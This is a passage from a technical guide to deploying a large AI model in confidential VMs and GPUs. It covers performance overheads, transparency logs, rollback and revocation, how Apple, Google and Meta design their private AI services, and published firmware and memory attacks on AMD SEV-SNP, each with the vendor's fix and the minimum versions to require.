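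On Blackwell, confidential computing adds about 10–15 microseconds to each exchange between GPUs. Confidential.ai attributes the multi-GPU overhead to NVLink encryption. Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption probably isn't the main cause for small messages. Using fewer GPUs reduces the overhead. For MiniMax-M2.7, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the eight GPUs' throughput.

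For the example model, one B200 and an adapted engine look like the best choice. The result for Qwen2.5-72B suggests a loss of perhaps 1–2%, although that model's weights were compressed and the loss reached 6.5% for some combinations of long prompts and answers. The loss is larger for fine-tuning. Verma and Drean measured 30% when training an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, and 21% when training all the weights.

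### Loading the 140 GB model

Loading is the one time when all the weights cross the PCIe link. Programs usually speed this up with "pinned" memory, which the operating system keeps in one place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. In confidential mode the GPU can't do that, and ordinary memory turns out to be faster. The times below are for copying 140 GB to one GPU at the speeds that Verma and Drean measured on a B300:

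| Type of memory | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 GB/s, 2.5 seconds | 4–11 GB/s, 13–35 seconds |
| Ordinary | 19.2 GB/s, 7.3 seconds | 15.0 GB/s, 9.3 seconds |

Confidential.ai's results for the B200 vary just as widely, from 3.5 GB/s in one test, at which the copy takes 40 seconds, to nearly 10 GB/s in another, at which it takes about 14. It found that only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, so adding threads doesn't help, but spreading the model over several GPUs does because each has its own encrypted session. With two GPUs at 10 GB/s each, the copy would take about seven seconds.

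The serving program also has to decrypt the stored weights before the driver encrypts them again for the GPU. At 13.9 GB/s, Confidential.ai's limit for one core, this adds another ten seconds. Both steps are short compared with downloading the model over a 10-gigabit connection, which takes 112 seconds, or hashing it on a CPU, which could take seven minutes.

Confidential mode will hardly slow a server that loads its model once a week. The delay recurs each time a server switches models or moves users' conversation data between main memory and the GPU. Yin and Wang found that restoring such data could take more than twice as long in confidential mode.

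### Direct encrypted access and later chips

The TDISP standard is meant to remove the bounce buffer. The confidential VM checks the GPU's attestation report and then lets the GPU read the VM's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. This would eliminate the extra copying and software encryption. Nvidia's software would also have fewer separate routes to protect, which is where Gu and colleagues found leaks. But the VM would have to trust the GPU more, since a faulty or malicious one could read the VM's memory.

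The software, the processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standard. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers, and that Linux gained its first support for device authentication and link encryption in February 2026. The standard was not yet available on Confidential.ai's test system in June.

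Confidential mode also limits models that need more than one server. It blocks the direct network transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use, so the data has to pass through the processors and their bounce buffers. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Nvidia promises "near-native performance" for it in *Confidential AI Solutions*. The company made a similar promise for Blackwell, where performance depended mostly on whether the inference engine had been adapted.

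## Updating, logging and withdrawing releases

The measurements that a verifier accepts soon go out of date. Software updates change the measurement or the init-data hash, and new processor firmware changes the version numbers in the attestation report. Meta releases a new base image for its confidential VMs every week to pick up kernel updates, according to its *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which describes the servers behind some of WhatsApp's AI features. An owner on the same schedule would have to update verifiers' accepted values weekly.

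The owner controls the key service and can easily update it. Users' apps also verify the server before sending it a prompt, but some people don't update their apps for months. An app with a fixed list of measurements would stop working as soon as the owner retired the last release on the list.

### Three acceptance policies

| Policy | What the verifier stores | Whom it trusts | What a new release requires |
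|---|---|---|---|
| Accept exact measurements | A list of approved hashes | Whoever reviews releases and edits the list | An update to every verifier |
| Accept anything a named developer signed | The developer's public key | Everyone who can use the signing key | A signature |
| Accept anything in a public log | The log's public key | The log's operator, and the outsiders who inspect its entries | A log entry |

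With an exact list, the verifier accepts nothing until someone has approved it. Kettle's verifiers approve builder images this way.

A signature policy avoids this work, but anyone who steals the signing key can produce a release that passes the check. The developer could also sign a special version for one user, perhaps under a court order, and nobody else would know it existed.

A log policy makes every release visible, but a log entry shows only that somebody published a release, not that the release is safe. If anyone can add entries, an attacker can too. A verifier should therefore also require the developer's signature.

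Logging helps people detect a bad release but doesn't prevent one, so it protects prompts better than weights. Someone who uses a malicious release to read prompts has to keep it running, and may get caught when a researcher examines the log entry, but someone stealing the weights needs the model's data key only once. In the example deployment, it makes sense for the key service to accept exact measurements and for users' apps to accept releases that are both signed and logged.

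### How a transparency log works

The operator of a transparency log hashes its entries in a Merkle tree, as Kettle does with a build's inputs, and signs the root. Suppose a log contains four releases, and the toy hash from the measured boot example gives them the values 105, 642, 318 and 577:

- First pair: 105642 mod 997 = 957
- Second pair: 318577 mod 997 = 534
- Root: 957534 mod 997 = 414

A server running the third release can prove to a user's app that the release is in the log. It sends an **inclusion proof** consisting of the two values the app can't compute, 577 and 957. The app hashes the release's hash, 318, with 577 to get 534, then hashes 957 with 534 to get 414, which matches the signed root. If the server were running an altered release with the hash 320, the app would get 540 and then 420, and would refuse to connect. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only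 about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A **consistency proof** shows that the operator has only added entries. If a fifth release has the hash 226, the new root is 414226 mod 997 = 471. Someone who remembers the old root, 414, needs only 226 to check this, though other log sizes can require a few more hashes. If the operator had also replaced the second release with one that hashes to 700, the new root would be 993. With a real hash function, the operator could not produce a consistency proof between the old root and that one.

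A dishonest operator can still keep two trees, one containing a malicious release for a chosen user and one without it for everyone else. Both trees give valid proofs. Independent servers called witnesses guard against this. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Users' apps accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If apps require k signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting trees need 2k signatures in total, and an honest witness signs only one tree. The operator therefore needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses to get both signed. If apps require three signatures out of five, one dishonest witness is enough. Requiring four raises that number to three, but the log then stops working if two witnesses are offline.

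Some verifiers skip the inclusion proof and accept the operator's signed promise that an entry is in the log. According to a blog post by Sachde, web browsers do this for website certificates and require promises from two logs to make cheating harder.

Somebody also has to monitor the log. The owner can run a program that raises an alarm when the log lists a release the pipeline didn't build. Such a release might be the first sign that someone has stolen the signing key.

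### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The original servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system instead of confidential VMs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how devices refuse unlogged software:

1. Apple signs a release and publishes the measurements of all its code in an append-only log.
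2. When a user makes a request, the device receives a list of servers that are likely to be free.
3. The device checks the servers' certificates and compares their attested measurements with the releases in the log.
4. It encrypts the request's key only to the servers that pass. A server running unlogged software can't decrypt the request.

Apple promises to publish the image of every production release so that researchers can compare it with the log. It has up to 90 days after the log entry to do so, or until the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although its log entry would remain as evidence. Apple also provides tools for running the software on a Mac.

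In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. Attestation of components that could leak users' data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker with one vendor's keys could not forge all the evidence. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

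### Google's Private AI Compute

Google runs its Gemini models in a similar service for phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that the company publishes a hash of each server program in a ledger before the program handles requests. But the phone relies on a key, not the ledger, to decide whether to trust a server. According to NCC Group's audit, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the phone has a fixed public key, and Google's internal services let a server use the matching private key only after checking its attestation report. If those services approved an altered server, the phone would accept it.

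Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a malicious insider, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the models. That is a good reason to accept some trust in Google, but it doesn't explain why, at the time of the audit, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check the software.

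The checking procedure also didn't explain how to validate the keys that endorse releases, so it would have passed a release endorsed with an attacker's key. One of its tools repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could have made a failed check look successful. Google says it has fixed the tool. In late 2025, Google still listed outside inspection of attestation evidence as a future feature.

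### Meta's Private Processing

Meta submits the hash of each release to a log that Cloudflare maintains, and Cloudflare returns a signature. The server includes this signature with its attestation report, and WhatsApp does not connect without it. Meta releases the programs to "eligible researchers". It also logs hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private, so outsiders can see when a prompt has changed but cannot read it.

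The log is not a Merkle tree, so if Cloudflare signed a release and left it out of the public list, the app would still accept it and researchers would have no proof to request. Hess, Hussain and colleagues recommended a Merkle tree for this reason in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025). Meta replied that an attack would need two separate companies to collude, and promised cryptographic verification in future versions. In its October 2026 description, Meta still calls the log a simple one.

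The audit also found errors in how Meta's software used the log:

- The app didn't check which of Meta's logs an entry came from. An engineer could have put a malicious image in an unmonitored test log, and phones would have accepted it.
- When a model or another private file failed its log check, the server printed an error and started anyway.

Meta fixed both before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in all, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four.

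| Service | What the device relies on | Who can examine the software | Who could hide a bad release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Measurements that match the public log | Anyone, after a delay of up to 90 days | Apple, until it has to publish the image |
| Private AI Compute | A key that Google's services control | Auditors whom Google admits | Google |
| Private Processing | Cloudflare's signature, an expiry date and a revocation list | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible | Meta and Cloudflare together |

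Apple's design lets outsiders check the most, but this comparison relies on Apple's own description of it. Outside auditors have published reports on the other two.

### Rollback

An old release with a known flaw still has a correct measurement, a valid signature, and a permanent log entry. An attacker who controls the host can therefore start the old release in a real TEE, pass attestation, and exploit the flaw. This attack is sometimes called "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

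Hess and colleagues describe how this could have worked at Meta. Researchers publish a flaw, and Meta patches it and logs a new image. Later, a malicious engineer starts the old image, directs users to it and extracts their data. The app didn't check the age of log entries, so it would have accepted the old image. The auditors rated this finding only "informational", which seems low for an attack that exposes users' messages.

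They suggested putting a version number in each image and a minimum version in the app, and later making every log signature expire after 24 hours. Meta chose expiry periods of weeks for base images and months for models, and added a revocation list for releases it must withdraw sooner.

Expiry dates need a trustworthy clock, because a host that can set the VM's clock back can make an expired release look current. Meta uses a counter in AMD's processors that the hypervisor can't alter, and sets the starting time from an authenticated time service. When one of its servers checks another, it uses the later of its own time and the time in the user's request.

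The host can reinstall old processor firmware as well. Meta's app originally read the firmware version from the attestation report, but compromised firmware can put a false version there. The app now checks the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key. This check still fails if an attacker has broken the secure processor's boot loader, since that can expose the signing keys for future firmware versions too.

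### When somebody finds a flaw

Suppose a malformed prompt can take over the serving program, and the owner also learns of a flaw in the processor's firmware. If nobody seems to be exploiting either flaw yet, the safest order is:

1. **Patch.** The pipeline builds and logs a fixed release, and the key service starts accepting it. The owner replaces the running VMs, and the cloud company installs new firmware on the hosts.
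2. **Raise the minimum firmware version**, once enough hosts have the update. An owner who rents servers has to wait for the cloud company.
3. **Remove the old reference values** from the key service, and add the old release to the revocation list that users' apps check.
4. **Rotate the keys** that the old release could have leaked. For the data key, this means re-encrypting the weights.

If the owner rotated the keys before the third step, an attacker could start the old release and request the new data key. If the owner raised the minimum or removed the old values before patching, servers that restarted would get no key. During an attack, the owner should remove the old values first and accept the outage.

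Removing a reference value doesn't stop a VM that is already running. Users' apps will refuse new connections to it, so prompts are soon safe. But the VM still has the decrypted weights in memory, and a hostile host can ignore the owner's instruction to shut the VM down and can continue attacking it. Revocation therefore protects weights only from VMs that haven't yet received the key.

### Fast revocation and outages

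The owner's key service can refuse an old release immediately. Revocation takes longer to reach users' apps because the list travels through the host, which can keep supplying an old copy. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. A hostile host could therefore hide a revocation for up to 24 hours.

A shorter lifetime reduces that delay, but the service stops sooner if Meta or Cloudflare can't sign new lists. The table keeps the three-hour schedule and varies the lifetime:

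| Signature lifetime | Longest time a host can hide a revocation | Time the last list remains valid after a missed update |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 21 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |

If the lifetime is four hours, a routine fault at night could take the whole service offline before an engineer fixes it. Six hours may be reasonable for a service with staff on call around the clock.

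A new minimum firmware version can take longer to reach users because Meta builds it into the app. An outdated copy of WhatsApp may keep accepting firmware that Meta considers unsafe.

### Who approves a release

If the pipeline's account can both build and approve releases, an intruder who takes it over can deploy malicious code. An intruder who takes over an account that can edit the key policy can do the same.

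The owner can require three of five people to sign each release, as with changes to the key policy, and have the key service and users' apps check the signatures. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of taking over each person's account in a given year, the chance of getting at least one would be 4.9%, and the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.001%. In practice the risks are rarely independent, because an intruder who controls the company's login system may get all five accounts at once. So the signers should keep their keys on separate hardware devices.

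The signers also need to know what they are signing. An intruder in the pipeline could show all three signers harmless source code next to the hash of a malicious image, so each signer should check the attested build record on their own machine, or rebuild the image if the build is reproducible. One of the five signers could be an automatic rebuilder that runs outside the pipeline.

If all the signers work for the owner, users still have to trust the owner. Hess and colleagues advised Meta that whenever it can't publish an image promptly, it should have an independent reviewer publicly confirm what the changes do. An app could also require the reviewer's signature, but a slow reviewer would then delay urgent patches.

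Withdrawing a release should need fewer signatures than approving one, because a mistaken approval can leak the weights permanently, while withdrawing a release by mistake only interrupts the service. The owner could let any one of the five signers withdraw a release and require three to restore it.

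## Attacks by a hostile host using software alone

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects the example model only if patched processors keep the host out and the key service can detect unpatched ones. In 2026 researchers published software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that undermined both conditions. The attacker must control the hypervisor and, for some attacks, also the BIOS (the motherboard firmware that starts the machine). AMD treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand an attacker who controls them.

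A hostile host could use these attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. If it can read the confidential VM's memory, it can copy the 32-byte data key and decrypt the 140 GB file it already has. If it can forge an attestation report, it can run its own program, present a report that describes the approved program, and receive the data key from the key service. In either case, the key service's log may contain only a normal key release.

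### How AMD derives attestation keys

Before SEV-SNP, AMD's processors signed attestation reports with one fixed key per chip. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key, and forge reports for any firmware version. AMD couldn't fix this with an update because the key never changed.

SEV-SNP uses a different key for each firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD derives it. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. Start-up code built permanently into the secure processor hashes this seed repeatedly, counting down from version 255, the highest possible:

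seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

Firmware at version 3 receives seed(3), which is the root seed hashed 252 times. Hashing it repeatedly gives seed(2), seed(1) and seed(0), so this firmware can compute the keys for versions 0 to 3. To get seed(4), it would have to find the input that hashes to seed(3), which is infeasible with a good hash function. The start-up code locks the root seed and erases the seeds for newer versions before it hands over control.

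AMD issues a separate certificate for each combination of chip and firmware version. Suppose version 3 has a flaw that version 4 fixes. Even an intruder with full control of version 3 can't make a signature that matches the certificate for version 4, so a key service that requires version 4 will reject the intruder's attestation report.

The final key depends on the versions of three layers of software: the secure processor's boot loader, the SEV firmware that runs after it, and the main processor's microcode (its lowest-level instructions). Each layer's chain starts from the previous layer's seed. An attacker who compromises the boot loader can therefore compute keys for every version of the SEV firmware and microcode, so a verifier has to set a minimum version for the boot loader too.

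### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

Anyone who obtains the root seed can compute the keys for all versions. Earlier researchers had extracted it by interfering with the chip's power supply, which requires physical access. In May 2026 Shen and Qin showed how to extract it with software alone from EPYC Milan (the 7003 series), the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to rewrite the flash memory that holds the motherboard's firmware. A server's remote management controller often allows that memory to be rewritten.

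MilanLaunchy, one of the attack's two parts, exploits a flaw in how the secure processor decrypts its firmware. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. The attacker reinstalls old firmware and can then run any code on the secure processor. By itself, this doesn't deceive a careful verifier, because the machine can only sign reports as the old firmware version.

BadFuse goes on to extract the root seed. AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this. One makes the chip accept firmware that the attacker has signed and labelled with a higher version number, and the other recovers the seed bit by bit through a side channel.

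With the root seed, the attacker can sign a report containing any measurement and any firmware version, even if the approved program isn't running anywhere.

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) does not discuss BadFuse, but it calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" and says the attack is impossible from firmware package MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards.

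AMD's reply is unconvincing for SEV-SNP because the host chooses which firmware to install, and the permanent start-up code does not stop it from installing an older version. According to Shen and Qin, the 2021 fix relied on versioned keys to let verifiers recognise a machine still running the vulnerable firmware. BadFuse defeats that check because it lets the attacker sign as the new version.

A firmware update probably can't make Milan's attestation trustworthy again, because it can't change the permanent start-up code, and an attacker who has learned a root seed would still know it. Shen and Qin propose remedies for future designs, including write protection for the fuses and a key derivation that depends on the firmware's contents as well as its version number. This key derivation would make rollback harder to support.

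Each chip has its own root seed, so breaking one doesn't reveal the keys of the others. But as with diversion attacks, one second-hand server is enough for an attacker unless the key service accepts only chips on a list. Such a list doesn't prevent an attack by the company that operates the listed machines. Shen and Qin ran their experiments on the EPYC 7413 and published their code. They did not show that BadFuse works on later generations.

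### Attacks on the processor's state

StackWarp, which researchers at Germany's CISPA centre disclosed in January 2026, corrupts a confidential VM's stack pointer. This value, held in the processor, marks the current end of the stack, the area of memory where programs keep temporary data and return addresses. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to an internal configuration bit that the hypervisor should not have been able to set. Changing the bit can shift the stack pointer of a confidential VM that shares a physical core with the attacker's code. The program in the VM then uses the wrong data or continues from the wrong place.

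A StackWarp attacker does not need to see decrypted memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, get past password checks, and run code in the VM's kernel. An intruder in the kernel could read the model's data key from memory without changing the launch measurement.

The researchers list Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as vulnerable, whereas AMD says that its first two server generations are unaffected. This disagreement doesn't matter to the model's owner, because those two generations don't support SEV-SNP. AMD released fixed microcode in July 2025, six months before the flaw became public. It didn't add the minimum versions for attestation to its bulletin until late February 2026, six weeks after disclosure.

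StackWarp resembles CacheWarp, an earlier attack from CISPA that undid some of a VM's memory writes. In a separate flaw, AMD's microcode loader did not check signatures properly, so an administrator could install malicious microcode. AMD warns that this could expose a confidential VM's data and let an attacker alter it. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's updates for these processor flaws raised the version numbers, so verifiers can require the fixes.

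The Skyfall attack reads data that a confidential VM has left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. AMD's caches use a short hash of the data's address as a hint to find it quickly. *SKYFALL* explains that if an address the attacker can use has the same hash as a protected one, the processor may briefly work with the protected data. The attacker can't read this data directly but can infer it from the timing of instructions.

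Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google found that a VM's saved state remains partly in the cache if the hypervisor deliberately makes the VM fail to start. They recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

The researchers made the second experiment easier by changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't change the kernel without altering the measurement, but the researchers say the attacker could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique, to advance the VM in tiny steps until the key appeared. The data key for the model's weights is a similar target, since it may pass through the registers as the serving program decrypts the file. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor, but it can't alter the VM or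 forge an attestation report.

AMD dates its microcode fix August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers a full firmware package in November, the month the attack became public.

### Attacks on memory routing

SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out of a VM's memory with the Reverse Map Table (RMP). This table records the owner and permissions of each 4 KB page, and the hardware checks it on every memory access. The RMP is itself stored in main memory, so it must also protect its own pages. If the secure processor doesn't fill in the table correctly at start-up, the hypervisor may be able to rewrite it.

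*RMPocalypse* (2025) had already described an attack on this start-up stage that affected every generation with SEV-SNP. Two later attacks by some of the same researchers at ETH Zurich reach the table in a different way. An AMD server chip has several pieces of silicon connected by a network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in this network send each request either to main memory or to a device, such as a network card.

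The secure processor sets these rules for main memory and protects them against changes, while the BIOS, which AMD doesn't trust, sets them for devices. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that, contrary to AMD's documentation, the network checks the device rules first. A malicious BIOS could therefore divert the secure processor's writes before they reached main memory.

The RMP starts out full of zeros, so a diverted write leaves an entry blank. With the table's protection missing, a hostile host can do the following:

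- **Turn on debugging** for a VM whose owner had forbidden it, then read and change the VM's memory.
- **Forge the measurement** in an attestation report, so that a malicious VM appears to be the approved one.

Fabricked requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access. The researchers confirmed that SEV-SNP started normally on a server with a modified BIOS. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD released fixes in November and December 2025 and published the flaw in April 2026. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes it to a missing check that the routing settings were locked. AMD's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes covers server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5, so an owner should follow the list.

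Mior, public since November 2026, breaks the same table in a different way. The researchers believe that the secure processor reads values back after writing them, so dropping the writes would cause an error. They instead diverted the writes to a graphics card's memory, which could return the expected values. Start-up finished normally, although part of the real table was still blank.

In tests on a Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135, the researchers enabled debugging on a protected VM and used the secure processor's debug commands to read and write its memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless one. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but could not change the BIOS on their machines of those generations.

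XCA's *Mior* (2026), the research project's own page, calls the attack software-only, but the host must control the memory of a card in the server as well as the hypervisor and the BIOS. Needing such a card would hardly hinder the operator of a GPU server.

Ciphertext hiding, an optional SEV-SNP feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, didn't prevent Mior. The fix for Fabricked doesn't prevent it either, because Mior exploits a separate flaw. AMD's SEV firmware update for Mior is dated August 12, 2026, and the full firmware package is planned for December.

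### Stale memory seen by the secure processor

Processors often change data in their caches before writing it back to main memory. Normally, when the secure processor reads a page, the hardware checks the main processor's caches for a newer copy. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn off this check for the secure processor.

The two processors can then read different contents from the same page. The secure processor may read an old value from main memory while the main processor has a newer one in its cache. The secure processor may also write a correct value that the main processor later overwrites with an outdated one from its cache.

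The researchers used this disagreement to forge the page in which the secure processor keeps a VM's attestation data and debugging policy. They could then enable debugging and read or change the VM's memory, even though the VM had passed attestation. Staleus requires control of only the hypervisor, so an intruder who can't modify the BIOS can still use it. The researchers confirmed the attack on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

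AMD's bulletin, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, says that practical exploitation of the attack depends on precise timing, but XCA reports a 100% success rate without stepping through the VM or needing particular software inside it. The timing requirement isn't much of an obstacle if the attack program can meet it every time. AMD published the bulletin in June 2026, but the fixes were already in the firmware packages it had released for Fabricked in late 2025.

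AMD's severity scores understate what these attacks can do. It rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, StackWarp 4.6 and Staleus 4.0 on the current version of the standard scale. It scored all three as causing no loss of confidentiality, yet researchers used Fabricked and Staleus to read protected memory, and StackWarp to recover a private key. A company that patches in order of severity would probably patch these flaws late.

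| Attack | What the host gains | What the host must control | SEV-SNP processors affected | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Forged reports for any firmware version | Hypervisor and firmware flash | Zen 3 (Milan) | 2021 for MilanLaunchy; no action on BadFuse |
| StackWarp | Control of programs in the VM, and through them its secrets | Hypervisor, on a core shared with the VM | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Microcode, July 2025 |
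| Skyfall | Register contents, including keys | Hypervisor | Tested on EPYC server chips | Microcode, August 2026 |
| Fabricked | Read and write access, forged measurements | Hypervisor and BIOS | Fixes cover Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Firmware, November to December 2025 |
| Mior | Read and write access, forged measurements | Hypervisor, BIOS and a suitable card | Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | SEV firmware, August 2026 |
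| Staleus | Read and write access | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Firmware, November to December 2025 |

A GPU's confidential mode doesn't make up for a broken confidential VM, because the VM's memory contains the GPU's session keys.

### Is Intel TDX safer?

All of these attacks target AMD, but that isn't good evidence that Intel's design is stronger. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both companies' checks on memory routing. They gave up on Intel's because they were "proprietary and undocumented", whereas AMD had published documentation and reference code. Some of the difference in the number of known attacks is therefore due to researchers being able to inspect more of AMD's design.

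Intel supplies signed software to configure each type of motherboard, while AMD lets the motherboard maker program many of the settings and checks them afterwards. Fabricked exploited a gap in AMD's checks. According to XCA, Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's TDX because TDX doesn't rely on a separate secure processor for its root of trust. Intel's approach avoids these mistakes, but outsiders have less opportunity to find others in it.

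TDX has also had software flaws. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich presented Heckler, an attack in which the hypervisor sends a VM malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its work and run other code. Heckler targets both TDX and SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. In November 2026 Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* reports (Kovacs, 2026).

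Reviews invited by the vendors allow a fairer comparison because the reviewers usually see material that other researchers can't. Google's security teams reviewed TDX with Intel's cooperation and reported ten confirmed security flaws in 2023. Google also worked with AMD to audit the firmware of AMD's secure processor before SEV-SNP's release and found multiple vulnerabilities, as Shen and Qin note. In February 2026, AMD (2026) published flaws from internal and outside audits, including one with a severity of 8.7 that could let a privileged attacker turn on a debugging interface in the chip.

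An owner has no good reason to assume that either is immune to a hostile host. The AMD attacks described above do not work on TDX, which is a reason to prefer TDX on an unpatched server. For patched servers, how quickly the cloud company installs updates probably matters more than the brand of processor.

### What the pipeline should require

The key service should set a minimum version for every layer that the attestation key covers. This works against Fabricked and StackWarp because neither reveals the root seed. A host with vulnerable firmware may be able to forge a measurement, but it can't sign as a newer version. The service has to read the version from AMD's certificate rather than from the report, as Meta's revised app does.

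The minimums for Zen 4 and Zen 5 in AMD's bulletins are below, in the hexadecimal notation that AMD uses:

| Processor | SEV firmware, for Fabricked | Microcode, for StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9004, Genoa | 1C | 56 |
| EPYC 9004, Genoa-X | 1C | 51 |
| EPYC 9004, Bergamo | 1C | 1B |
| EPYC 9005, Turin | 05 | 51 |
| EPYC 9005, Turin Dense | 05 | 4E |

These version numbers are comparable only within one type of processor. If an owner applied Turin's minimum of 05 to every server, vulnerable Genoa firmware at version 1B would pass.

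The minimums also predate the August 2026 fixes, so they don't stop Mior or Skyfall. The owner needs to raise them once the cloud company has installed those fixes. Until then, the owner can either accept the risk or move the model to unaffected hardware.

Staleus is harder to check because AMD's bulletin gives no minimum version for attestation. The Staleus fix came in the same firmware packages as the Fabricked fix, so meeting the Fabricked minimum suggests that a host has both. This isn't proof, because AMD lets a host update the SEV firmware separately from the rest of the package. An owner should also get the cloud company to confirm which full package it has installed.

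**The key service should reject all EPYC Milan processors.** AMD's bulletins list minimum versions for Milan too, but an attacker with the root seed can forge a report that meets them. AMD uses a separate root certificate for each processor generation, so the key service can reject Milan by no longer trusting its root. An owner who can't avoid Milan should restrict the key service to known machines and accept that their operator could still forge reports.

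Old evidence needs the same treatment as old firmware. The key service requires a fresh report from each server, but the pipeline also stores signed records of builds, training runs and evaluations. A host that used Mior before the fix could have run a malicious builder and signed its output with the approved builder's measurement, and updating the host later doesn't correct that record.

The firmware version in each stored report shows which records to reject. A date is less reliable, because someone could leave a server unpatched and use it to sign false records years later. For Milan, the version isn't enough to decide which records to reject, so the owner should distrust any record that depends only on a Milan signature.

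A build record is easy to replace. The owner reruns the build on patched hardware, which takes less than half an hour for the 20-minute build considered earlier, and compares the result with the original if the build is reproducible. Evaluations are usually easy to repeat too.

Training records are much more expensive to replace. An owner who fine-tuned the model on a vulnerable server can either repeat the work or keep the record and treat its claims about the data and settings as no more reliable than the server operator's word. Keeping the record may be reasonable if the owner operated the server, but it is a weaker choice if the customer wanted attestation because they didn't trust the operator.

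## Attacks by someone with physical access

Firmware updates stop most of the software attacks on SEV-SNP, but they can't fix a weakness in how server processors encrypt main memory. That memory is in modules that plug into the motherboard, and data travels to and from them over exposed wires called the memory bus. Someone who can open the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket, and then watch or interfere with the traffic. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks of this kind on Intel's and AMD's TEEs.

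### Deterministic memory encryption

The processor encrypts data with AES just before sending it to memory, using the data's physical address as an extra input. As Asad and colleagues explain, the same data therefore encrypts differently at different addresses, so an attacker can't copy an encrypted block to another address and have it decrypt correctly. But the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

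Suppose a program in the confidential VM writes four secret bits, one after another, to the same address. The ciphertexts below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Write | Secret bit | Ciphertext at address 1 | The same bit at address 2 | At address 1, with a counter that changes at every write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9C | 41 | E7 |
| Second | 0 | 27 | B8 | 03 |
| Third | 1 | 9C | 41 | 5A |
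| Fourth | 1 | 9C | 41 | D8 |

An eavesdropper watching address 1 records 9C, 27, 9C, 9C. If the eavesdropper knows that the first bit is 1, the rest must be 0, 1 and 1. The eavesdropper can work this out without knowing the key or breaking AES.

An attacker who can also interfere with memory can stop the second write from taking effect. The memory then still contains 9C, and the processor decrypts it to 1 without detecting that it should have been 0. Preventing this requires freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the most recently written value.

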